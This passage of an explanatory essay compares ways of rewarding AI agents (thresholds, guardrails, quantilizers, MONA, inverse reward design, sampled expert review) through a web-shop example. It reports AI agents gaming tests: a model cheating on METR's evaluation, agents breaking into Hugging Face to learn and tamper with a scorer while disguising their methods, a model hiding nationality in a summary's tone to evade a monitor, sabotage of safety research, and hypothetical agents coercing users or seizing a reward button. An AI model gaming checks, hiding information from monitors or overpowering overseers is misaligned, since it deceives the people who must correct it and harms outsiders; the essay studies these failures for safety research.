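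This works best if honest patches can pass easily. In the earlier example, where one patch in 1,000 breaks the timer, suppose the owner accepts any patch with a reading of at least 2. About 8% of honest patches pass, and broken timers account for only 1.3% of all passes. At a threshold of 5, only 0.02% of honest patches pass, and about 83% of passes come from broken timers, so training on those passes would mostly reward broken timers. A threshold also discards information that the overseer may need. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to consider very large gains or losses.

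Guardrail conditions deal with attributes that the main metric leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant and its objective gives the others their correct value, any improvement in its objective is a real improvement. But the robot has to know what the unmentioned attributes are, which they acknowledge is difficult. A guardrail on payment errors doesn't protect customers' privacy, and it may lead the agent to cut corners on privacy instead.

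Guardrails are also noisy, so a harmful patch is more likely to get through by chance if the agent makes repeated attempts. In the shop's one-week comparison of error rates, a patch that added 0.2 percentage points would pass about three times in ten. If the agent submits ten such patches and each gets an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The owner therefore needs a stricter test as the number of attempts grows.

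Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the objective as the situation changes. In the example with engineering hours, the owner could reward speed until it has received 50 hours, and then either stop or reward safe payments. They prove that repeated updates can keep improving the result if the robot wastes nothing, makes small changes between updates and pursues whatever the person currently values most. The owner also has to notice when payment safety has become more valuable than speed, which is hard if nobody measures safety.

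Another option is to hold back a metric during training and use it only to check the result. This assumes that the held-back metric doesn't share the flaws of the training metric. Wang and colleagues' model that learned to praise itself did much worse at following instructions, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a language model, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge gave higher scores to the same habits that training had rewarded. A more independent metric is a better check, so a timer on customers' phones would test a server's timer better than a second timer on the same server would.

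A held-back metric also loses its value with use. If the shop trains 50 agents and launches the one with the best hidden score, it has optimised for that score too. The shop then needs fresh data or a different check, such as a human audit.

The overseer can also limit the optimisation itself. Developers using RLHF usually do this by penalising KL divergence from the starting model, but the penalty works poorly when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model produces a worthless answer once in 100,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of a million. If training raises the answer's frequency to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.004. By comparison, always choosing the best of 1,000 ordinary answers gives a divergence of 5.9. So a model can stay very close to its starting point and still get most of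 its reward from a scoring mistake. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of scores this extreme in the reward models they tested, but warn that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top share q of options instead of always taking the best. Doing so makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. The table assumes that one patch in 1,000 does serious hidden harm, and takes the true values from the model with normal errors:

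| How the owner chooses | Expected true value | Highest possible chance of a harmful patch |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 10% |
| The best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% |

Choosing from the top 10% gives the owner about half the benefit of taking the best of 1,000 patches, with at most a 1% risk of harm. This is a good tradeoff if the agent's ordinary patches are mostly safe and the owner needs only a few of them. If the owner makes 100 such choices, each with a 1% risk, the chance of at least one harmful patch is again 63%.

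The protection also weakens if the developer trains the agent on the selected patches. Each round of imitating the top 10% can make a harmful kind of patch ten times as common. After three rounds it could be 1,000 times as common, so a fault that began in one patch in 1,000 could appear in nearly all patches.

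## Whether rewarding results is riskier than rewarding approved actions

In the earlier example with 1,000 patches, the timers broke by accident. A capable agent could also interfere with a timer because training has taught it that this pays. Some AI safety researchers therefore want developers to use approval-based reward, which means rewarding actions that an overseer endorses in advance, whatever follows from them. Their case against rewarding results goes like this:

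1. A reward for a reading pays for every route to that reading.
2. Some of those routes alter the measurement or harm people.
3. Capable systems find routes that their overseers don't foresee.
4. If an agent earns reward only for steps that an overseer endorses in advance, it gains nothing from steps the overseer can't justify.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since guardrail conditions rule out some ways of earning the reward but leave the others available. The next two are claims about how AI systems behave. The last holds only if the agent can't persuade the overseer to approve a bad step. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters approved most of the wrong answers when a model argued for them well.

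### A fast page and a fast log

A shop owner wants a web page to load quickly, but an agent trained on the server's log is rewarded when the log records a low load time. Measurement tampering means making the recorded value look right without fixing what it measures. In this case, the agent could alter the log without making the page faster.

| What the agent does | Is the page fast? | Does the log show a fast page? |
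|---|---|---|
| Removes a repeated request | Yes | Yes |
| Removes the fraud check | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves slow loads out of the log | No | Yes |
| Draws an empty frame that stops the timer | No | Yes |

A second timer on customers' phones could reveal the missing loads but not the loss of the fraud check, because the page really is faster and the harm isn't in its loading time. Blocking the agent's access to the log would protect the records but wouldn't stop the empty-frame trick, which changes neither the timer nor the log.

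### What current systems do when they can game a test

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

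| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But the gap shows that a developer who trained on the raw test results would be rewarding cheating, because those results don't distinguish an honest pass from a cheat. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

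A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting a cybersecurity benchmark scored by a program, and some of its tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and not to steal answers. A summary with the same title by one of the three investigators (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents usually wanted to know this so they could trick or tamper with the scorer, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

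The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they reached an answer, so they worked to make illegitimate methods look legitimate. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents' behaviour suggests that checking an agent's methods afterwards isn't enough to avoid the problem, because an agent can try to game that check too.

METR's account has gaps because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the material, and lacked records of some of the activity. Still, the incident is good evidence that some ways of getting a passing score harm outsiders and that developers don't foresee all of them, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

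Neither case shows that training on results caused the behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on different rewards.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to game its tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to game the tests and also began to misbehave in other settings. For example, it sabotaged safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers changed the training instructions to present the gaming as acceptable in that context, the model misbehaved less in other settings, even though it gamed the tests just as often.

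*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different result. Its model learned to game tests through reinforcement learning alone and sometimes found new tricks in new settings, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. The results may differ because MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had first learned about gaming from text, so it may have connected the tricks with a wider idea of bad behaviour. A model that cheats on one kind of test won't necessarily behave badly everywhere.

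### Removing the payoff from a later step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method designed to work even when the overseer can't recognise cheating. It applies to agents that act in several steps, such as writing a timer and then changing the page.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it:

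credit for step 1 = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead uses

credit for step 1 = immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

After each step the agent takes, the overseer judges the step's likely value without seeing what it leads to, and training adjusts the agent based on that judgement. Rewards for later steps never count towards earlier ones. The agent can still learn long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

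Suppose the agent can begin by writing either an accurate timer or a simpler one that stops too early. The overseer doesn't notice that the simple timer is faulty but thinks the other looks slightly more useful. With γ = 1 and no other reward at the first step, the credit for each timer would be:

| Timer | Overseer's forecast | Later reward for the load time | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
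|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Stops early | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the faulty timer because that timer makes the next step easy to pass. MONA favours the accurate timer, even though nobody has noticed the fault in the other one. But if the overseer preferred the faulty timer's shorter code and gave it a score of 0.9, MONA would train the agent to write faulty timers.

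Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. They prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has one to influence the overseer's forecast, for example by making a poor step sound useful. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

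### Three small worlds

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, unseen tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

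In the second setting, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

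The ordinary model learned to encode an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary for its own later use. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, income exceeded expenses by only $355 a year. The model presented this favourably for the Welsh applicant but warned that it needed careful consideration for the English one. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

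The experiment shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but it's weak evidence that monitoring taught the ordinary model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used tone. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting is a grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead can use one block to obstruct the camera and then collect the reward twice. With MONA the agent pushed in one block and stopped, but with a longer planning horizon it learned to obstruct the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they could still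 find a horizon that worked without leading to cheating.

These experiments don't directly compare rewarding results with rewarding approved actions. To isolate the effect of the horizon, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards in the two language-model settings. Even the MONA model was rewarded for code that passed tests, which is a measured result. The experiments show the benefit of preventing a later reward from reinforcing an earlier step, in settings the researchers designed to allow a multi-step cheat.

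### When approval depends on results

Another experiment in the loan task tested approval more directly. Instead of using a forecast for the rewritten application, the researchers passed it to a fixed copy of the model and scored the copy's decision. Gaming returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality.

This result seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that a shopping chatbot became more helpful when its judge learned what shoppers had bought, but the two systems misbehaved in different ways. The chatbot misled people within a single conversation, and seeing the outcome exposed its false claims. The loan agent cheated in a way that made the outcome look excellent. Although later feedback helps when the result reveals the problem, it can reward a problem that the result hides. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of problem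 to expect can't rely on these experiments alone to choose safely between the two methods.

Overseers can also reward results by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to estimate how useful each step will be. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without anyone objecting that the agent shouldn't use nationality.

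### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way won't learn a plan whose value only becomes clear later. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have difficulty producing a move like "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. This difficulty is an example of the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

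Another drawback is that MONA can reward ordinary mistakes. The shop's engineers would have endorsed the useless cache, so MONA would have rewarded it, and the measured fall in performance wouldn't have corrected the agent. The engineers could study past caches to make better forecasts next time. But the more closely their approval tracks the results of the agent's own actions, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

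Developers can compromise between the two approaches by crediting each action with rewards from the next few steps. In the grid setting, a longer horizon generally improved performance and made cheating more common. Developers also have to decide how much work counts as one step. If a step is a whole day's work, the agent can cheat within it, but if a step is a single line of code, the overseer may not be able to tell what the line is for.

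For the systems of January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised closer monitoring first, and MONA only for special cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They thought those systems posed limited risks and that developers could probably detect and fix their cheating. The Hugging Face incident makes their assessment of limited risk look dated. But it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the attack, since nobody has published a test of the method on agents like the ones involved.

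### Feedback on each step is a separate choice

Researchers had already compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. Uesato and colleagues proposed step-by-step supervision for mathematical word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. It gives the model more detailed guidance because it can penalize a wrong step even if the final answer is right.

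MONA also scores each step, but later rewards can't count toward earlier steps, and the overseer can't base a step's score on what the step led to. The ordinary models that cheated in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments also had feedback on every step, so that feedback alone didn't prevent the cheating.

The second restriction rules out some popular ways to score steps automatically. For example, a developer might score a line of reasoning by how often the model reaches the right answer after writing it. That score still comes from results, even though the method looks like supervision of the process. The method may suit mathematics, where there is a reliable answer and no customer to harm, but in the loan task it would have rewarded the biased summaries.

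### Letting users correct the reward

Silver and Sutton respond differently to the danger of a badly chosen metric. They propose a two-level system in which the lower level combines measured signals into a reward and the upper level uses feedback about the user's satisfaction to correct the mix. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count.

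For the shop, suppose the reward is

speed score − w × refund score.

Removing the page where customers review their order raises the speed score by 3 and the refund score by 2. With w = 1, the agent gains 1 point, so it removes the page. Customers complain, the owner reports dissatisfaction, and the system raises w to 2. The agent now loses 1 point by removing the page, so it learns to put the page back. A small amount of human judgement has corrected the reward, and the agent can keep using the corrected reward without asking anyone.

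This works if the owner hears about the harm and can still correct the reward. An agent that hid the refund form would lower the refund score and could also keep complaints from reaching the owner, so both levels might appear to improve. Silver said in a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the scheme would fail for very capable agents. If the reward for fitness depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could tamper with the measurement by taking the tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could also imprison the user and force them to exercise constantly, in which case the recorded steps would be real.

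Byrnes thinks adding the user's satisfaction to the reward wouldn't solve this, because the agent could then gain by pressuring or manipulating the user. Adjusting the weights on a hundred different signals wouldn't help either in what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", where every possible combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible.

That objection depends on every combination being bad. Byrnes gives examples and invites anyone to propose a reward that he can't find a way to game, but he doesn't prove the claim. His examples also assume an agent that can overpower people and keeps pushing for more reward. A coaching app that can only send messages can't imprison anyone, though it may still learn to nag or mislead.

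### Can developers fix problems as they appear?

Byrnes accepts that developers can usually notice bad behaviour, stop the system, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working until an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it. A commenter on his essay suggested that a sympathetic reader of Silver wouldn't see an emergency, because developers will have time to improve their methods before agents can do irreversible harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a practical solution.

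Another commenter suggested that gaming might limit how capable such agents become. An agent that produces convincing papers with false results isn't much use as a scientist, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build a very powerful one. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of chess leave little room for cheating.

Byrnes answered by describing a reward button. The owner asks the agent to make money and presses the button only after the money has arrived and a long check has found nothing wrong. This rewards a verified result, so it could produce a useful agent without anyone solving the general problem. He thinks it would work until the agent could seize the button. He doesn't think it would work for AI safety research, where people can examine a false argument at length and still accept it.

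A third commenter argued that an agent would learn early in training, while it was still too weak to coerce people successfully, that trying to brings bad feedback. The commenter thought that if the agent later did something terrible, the more likely cause would be that it had learned the wrong goal from its rewards. Byrnes replied that a good learner revises early lessons, as when a chess program first learns not to lose its queen and later learns when to sacrifice it.

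### Today's language models and tomorrow's agents

Much of this disagreement is about agents that don't exist yet. Byrnes is concerned with systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and keep learning while they work. Language models first learn by predicting human-written text, and he thinks they get much of their behaviour from it. He therefore accepted in 2025 a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence about its character, but he wouldn't treat apparent kindness as evidence in the agents that Silver and Sutton propose.

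There is now strong evidence that language models game tests and sometimes harm outsiders while doing so. The evidence that gaming makes them worse in other ways is mixed, and the evidence that they pass themselves hidden information comes from a small model in an artificial task. The claims that an agent will take control of its users' feedback or conceal its aims indefinitely are forecasts based on what would earn the most reward.

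In April 2025, Byrnes described the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model as a minor problem that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. That forecast has gone badly. Fourteen months later, METR found record levels of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which slightly supports the commenter who doubted that such fixes would last. But even when METR counted cheating as failure, it roughly estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time, so frequent cheating hasn't prevented models from becoming capable.

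### What would settle the disagreement

The table shows where each group disagrees with the safety argument, and what evidence should change its mind:

| Position | Disputed premise | Evidence against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton: let users correct the reward | Bad routes will stay hidden long enough to matter | Agents keep users satisfied while causing harm that those users would reject |
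| Liang and colleagues: judge after the outcome | Approval in advance withholds reward from bad steps | Judges who know the outcome still reward agents that have manipulated it, in realistic tasks |
| Farquhar and colleagues: use MONA for much more capable systems | None, for those systems | Agents trained with MONA mislead their overseers as often as ordinary agents game results |
| Byrnes: neither method is enough | None, but approval gives up too much long-term planning | An agent trained with MONA matches an ordinary one on long, open-ended work |

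No published experiment tests all of these positions together. Researchers could train copies of one agent with each method on the same long tasks, including some with a loophole that the overseers don't know about. Separate investigators who knew about the loophole would then check what each agent had done. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommended that future work train an agent and measure its success more directly.

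Counting the cheating that developers notice would be a poor substitute. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI caught it and would probably catch something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether a model behaved better or just hid its misbehavior would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't normally get before a model's release.

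## Using metrics and judgement together

Before a metric can show whether an agent has succeeded, somebody has to choose what to measure, over what period, how good the number must be, and whose results count. Critics of measured outcomes argue that metrics therefore only hide human judgement and can't replace it.

Suppose the agent speeds up the checkout page by replacing the standard payment button with a picture of one that has no text label. Nearly every load now finishes in 1.6 seconds. But customers who use a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud to blind people, can't pay because the software can't identify the button. If they make up 1% of visitors, the page still easily meets a target that covers 95% of loads. It also passes the guardrail condition on errors, because a payment can't fail if the customer never presses the button.

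Total sales would barely reveal the problem. Suppose 5,000 people see each version of the page and 60% of visitors normally buy. Losing every screen-reader user would lower that to 59.4%, but the difference between the two pages' purchase rates varies by about one percentage point by chance. If the shop counted the 50 screen-reader users in each group separately, it would see about 30 purchases with the old page and none with the new one. Whether the shop noticed the problem in that week's data would therefore depend on whether somebody had decided that this group mattered.

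The shop might also struggle to find these customers in its logs, since browsers don't normally report that a visitor uses a screen reader. It would be easier to require that a tester can complete an order using a screen reader.

### Does choosing the metric make it subjective?

The critics are right that choosing the success condition is a value judgement. No measurement can show whether a faster page is worth shutting out 1% of customers. But the verdict is still less subjective than an engineer's approval, because people who disagree about whether the owner's written condition is a good one can read the same logs and agree on whether the page met it. The owner also makes the judgement once instead of for every patch, and in a form that others can dispute. A blind customer can object that "95% of loads" permits the shop to exclude her much more easily than she can challenge an engineer's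 feeling that the patch looks fine.

The need to choose a metric isn't a reason to prefer human ratings, because somebody also has to choose the raters, the question, and how much each rating counts. A panel of sighted raters, for example, would probably approve the picture button.

A drawback of stating the judgement in advance is that the owner may not yet know what they want. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that in some tasks, people work out their goal only by reacting to drafts and alternatives. The argument is theoretical and fits design or writing better than load times, but even the shop's owner might not realise that the order-review page matters until they see a checkout without it. The owner should then change the condition for the next patch, because changing it to rescue a patch they already like would mean judging by preference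 again.

### What perfect instruments would leave out

Even if the owner could measure every result exactly, they might object to how the agent achieved it. Some of these objections can become constraints on conduct, which software checks against a record of what the agent did. Others depend on a person recognising the problem:

| What results omit | A constraint the shop can write | What a person has to recognise |
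|---|---|---|
| Consent | The shop stores a card only if the customer ticked a box | The customer thought the box was compulsory |
| Honesty | "Only two left" must match the stock record | The message is true but misleading, because 500 more arrive in an hour |
| Legality | Customer data stays on approved servers | An existing law covers something the shop has never done before |
| Means | The agent contacts only listed servers | The agent has found a harmful method that nobody thought to forbid |

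A supporter of measured outcomes could correctly reply that a complete enough measurement would include lies, since they are also events in the world. But including them makes conduct part of the criterion, which is what the critics wanted. In practice, load times, sales and refunds could all be the same whether or not a customer had agreed to something, so an owner who cares about the difference has to check for it directly.

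Constraints work best for behavior that someone has foreseen and that leaves a clear trace. Technical limits are usually stronger than instructions, but they can also fail. For example, OpenAI's agents communicated despite measures meant to isolate them.

Some decisions also need a person who will answer for them. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a physician who must authorise a treatment that an AI system recommends, because the physician remains responsible for it. This reason for human review would still apply even if the system gave better recommendations than the physician.

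### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the worry about metrics from one company to a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error can't help Bob find out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

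Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. People will then rely on measurable stand-ins for their goals, which will gradually stop working. For example, police forces might aim to reduce complaints and end up suppressing them. He thinks people will be able to fix such problems for a while by improving the metrics and adding restrictions. Eventually, the system may become too complex for people to understand. They would then have to fix it by trial and error too, which again means pursuing something easy to measure.

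One reply is that people usually notice when a formal target gives absurd results. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He changed the constraints several times and finally relied on common sense instead. OpenAI likewise withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days of releasing it.

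But the reply applies only to failures that people can see, and the hospital algorithm's bias didn't show up in its cost predictions. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) also suggests why people might not fix a problem they had noticed. A company that acts alone may lose to its competitors, and those who profit may lobby against new rules. Most figures may still be improving, so people may disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society may also come to depend on the systems, or the systems may resist correction. These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't show how likely the outcome is.

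Christiano's argument also counts against training on preferences. His examples of easy-to-measure goals include persuading someone and raising their reported satisfaction, and a system trained on ratings might learn to do such things. The argument therefore supports keeping some checks outside training, whether from people or instruments, more than it supports replacing metrics with ratings.

### People before or after the metric

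The simplest combination is for people to set the conditions for success and then use metrics to judge each case. This takes little effort for thousands of similar tasks and lets the owner consult affected customers before the agent starts, but it misses any harm that nobody listed.

The metric can instead act as a screen, with people reviewing only the work that passes. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 patches, 100 of them good. The metric passes 80% of the good patches and 10% of the bad ones, while reviewers accept 80% of the good ones they see and 20% of the bad ones. If the mistakes are independent, the results are:

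| Method | Patches to review | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric only | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Reviewers only | 1,000 | 80 | 180 |
| Metric, then reviewers | 170 | 64 | 18 |

The combination accepts far fewer bad patches, but it rejects 36 of the 100 good ones. It works less well if the same trick fools both the metric and the reviewers, which becomes more likely if developers train the agent on the combined result of the two. If a live trial could do lasting harm, human review should come first, before customers see the patch, and measurement afterwards.

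### Treating the metric as evidence about the goal

In both arrangements, the agent can still take the stated metric to be the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should instead treat the metric as evidence of what its designer wanted. It asks which goals would have made this metric a sensible choice in the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that

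P(stated metric | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the metric produces in those situations),

where β describes how good the designer is at choosing metrics. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the metric to the likely goals.

Suppose the owner tells the agent to maximise speed. The agent thinks the owner is equally likely to care only about speed or to also want to keep the order-review page. When the owner chose the metric, the only patch under discussion compressed images, which is worth 1 under either goal. The instruction therefore fits both goals equally well, and the odds stay at 50–50.

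The agent now discovers that it can remove the review page. This would be worth 3 if the owner cares only about speed and −5 if the page matters. An agent that takes the metric literally removes the page, but one that allows for both goals calculates an expected value of −1 for removing it, so it compresses the images instead.

The result would be different if the owner had known about this option and could have asked for "speed, but keep the review page". With β = 1, an owner who wanted to keep the page would have asked only for speed with probability

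e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e¹) ≈ 0.25%.

For an owner who cared only about speed, the probability is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. The chance that the page matters falls from 50% to about 0.3%, so the agent can remove it. The same instruction is much better evidence when its author knew about the alternatives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off grass, without considering that it might meet lava. A robot that follows this reward exactly as written drives through the lava, while one that is unsure whether the designer wants it to avoid lava, and plans cautiously, goes round it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward or comparing each state with a familiar reference point.

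The method only works if the agent's list of possible goals includes something close to the right one. If the list omits access for blind customers, the agent will be confident in the wrong goal. The agent can also be too cautious, since almost any new idea is risky under some possible goal. But the method accounts for doubt about the goal before anyone complains, whereas Silver and Sutton's two-level reward relies on users reporting dissatisfaction first.

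*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how an agent could combine a stated metric with other evidence, such as people's comparisons, corrections and decisions to switch it off. If the signals are independent once the goal is known, the agent multiplies their probabilities under each possible goal. This overstates the evidence when several signals share a mistake. For example, an owner who wrongly thinks that nobody needs the review page may choose a bad metric and then approve its results. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

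### Prices for some harms, limits for others

Once an overseer knows which harms matter, they still have to weigh them against the benefits. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest putting prices on some harms and strict limits on others. They developed the method for language-model systems, and define

net value = value delivered − λ × (running costs + retries + human review + expected cost of priced failures).

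The expected harm of a failure is its probability times the damage it does, and λ converts that harm into the units used for value. Some harms, such as a leak of sensitive personal data, can't sensibly be expressed in those units, so the sum excludes them. Each one has a maximum permitted probability instead, and the overseer compares net values only among systems that stay within every limit.

Suppose the shop can store card details so that returning customers pay with one click. It allows at most one leak per 100,000 orders. With everything in dollars and λ = 1, the two versions might compare like this:

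| Per order | Stores cards | Doesn't store cards |
|---|---|---|
| Value delivered | $3.00 | $2.70 |
| Running costs | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Wrong deliveries (1% × $40) | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Net value | $2.50 | $2.20 |
| Chance of a leak | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The version that stores cards has the higher net value, but it breaks the limit, so the shop has to use the other one.

Abbas and colleagues say the limits should hold for each affected group, because an average can hide who bears a risk. If the shop allows at most 1% of customers to be unable to pay, the picture button passes overall but fails for screen-reader users, none of whom can pay. Abbas and colleagues also say that a harm should normally have a limit instead of a price if it falls on people who didn't accept the risk. Because companies benefit from loose limits and low prices, the paper argues that companies shouldn't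 set these numbers alone, and suggests involving regulators, independent overseers or the people at risk.

The method makes these choices visible, but it doesn't show how to measure rare harms. To be 95% confident that leaks occur in fewer than one in 100,000 orders, the shop would need about 300,000 orders with no leaks. At 10,000 orders a week, that would take 30 weeks. *RADE* is also a conceptual paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show that overseers who use the method make better decisions.

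### Estimating success from a sample of reviews

People can also check whether a metric deserves the trust placed in it. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and the metric passes 90% of them. Experts review 400 randomly chosen passes and reject 30%. If no task that failed the metric was actually good, the true success rate is about

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%,

with a 95% margin of

0.9 × 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 4 percentage points.

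A manager who saw only the metric would have reported 90%. To test the assumption about failures, the experts could also review 100 of the 1,000 failed tasks. If they accept 20, the estimate rises from 63% to 65%. Even if every failed task were good, the estimate couldn't exceed 73%, apart from sampling error.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining plentiful automatic measurements with a few trusted ones. The shop first takes the metric's average over the large set, then uses the reviewed sample to estimate and subtract the metric's error:

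estimated success = average metric − average of (metric − expert verdict).

A pass or an acceptance counts as 1, and a failure or a rejection as 0. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (metric − expert verdict) / n + variance of the metric / N),

where n is the number of reviewed tasks and N is the number with only a metric reading. The estimate stays valid even when the metric is badly biased, but a more accurate metric gives a narrower margin.

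Suppose the experts review 400 tasks chosen at random from all 10,000. Of these, 360 passed the metric, and the experts reject 108 of them. The other 40 failed, and the experts accept eight. The metric overstates the success rate by (108 − 8) / 400, or 25 points, so the estimate is 90% − 25% = 65%. The margin of error is 4.7 points, the same as if the shop had used only the experts' verdicts.

The metric is too crude here to save any reviewing at its current weight, but the shop can do slightly better by giving it less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and *PPI++* (2023) gives a method for choosing a good one. Here the best weight is about one half, which cuts the margin to 4.4 points, as about 44 extra reviews would. If the metric and the experts disagreed on only 5% of tasks, equally often in each direction,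 the margin would be about 2.4 points. Without the metric, the shop would need roughly 1,500 reviews to achieve that.

The calculation depends on knowing how likely each task was to be chosen, so the experts can't pick whichever tasks interest them. They can still review a larger share of risky tasks. If they review 20% of risky tasks and 2% of routine ones, each reviewed risky task counts as five and each reviewed routine task as 50. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes this kind of weighting. The shop should also use fresh reviews for the final estimate, since a metric adjusted to match the first 400 verdicts will look more accurate on them than it is.

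### When the experts are wrong

Prediction-powered inference corrects the metric towards the experts' verdicts, so any systematic mistake in those verdicts carries over. If the true share of good work among the passes is p, the share that experts accept is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b,

where a is how often they reject good work and b is how often they accept bad work. In the sample of 400 passes, they accepted 70%. If they make each mistake 10% of the time, p is actually 75%, and the agent's overall success rate is 67.5% instead of 63%. If they never reject good work but accept 20% of bad work, the rate is only about 56%.

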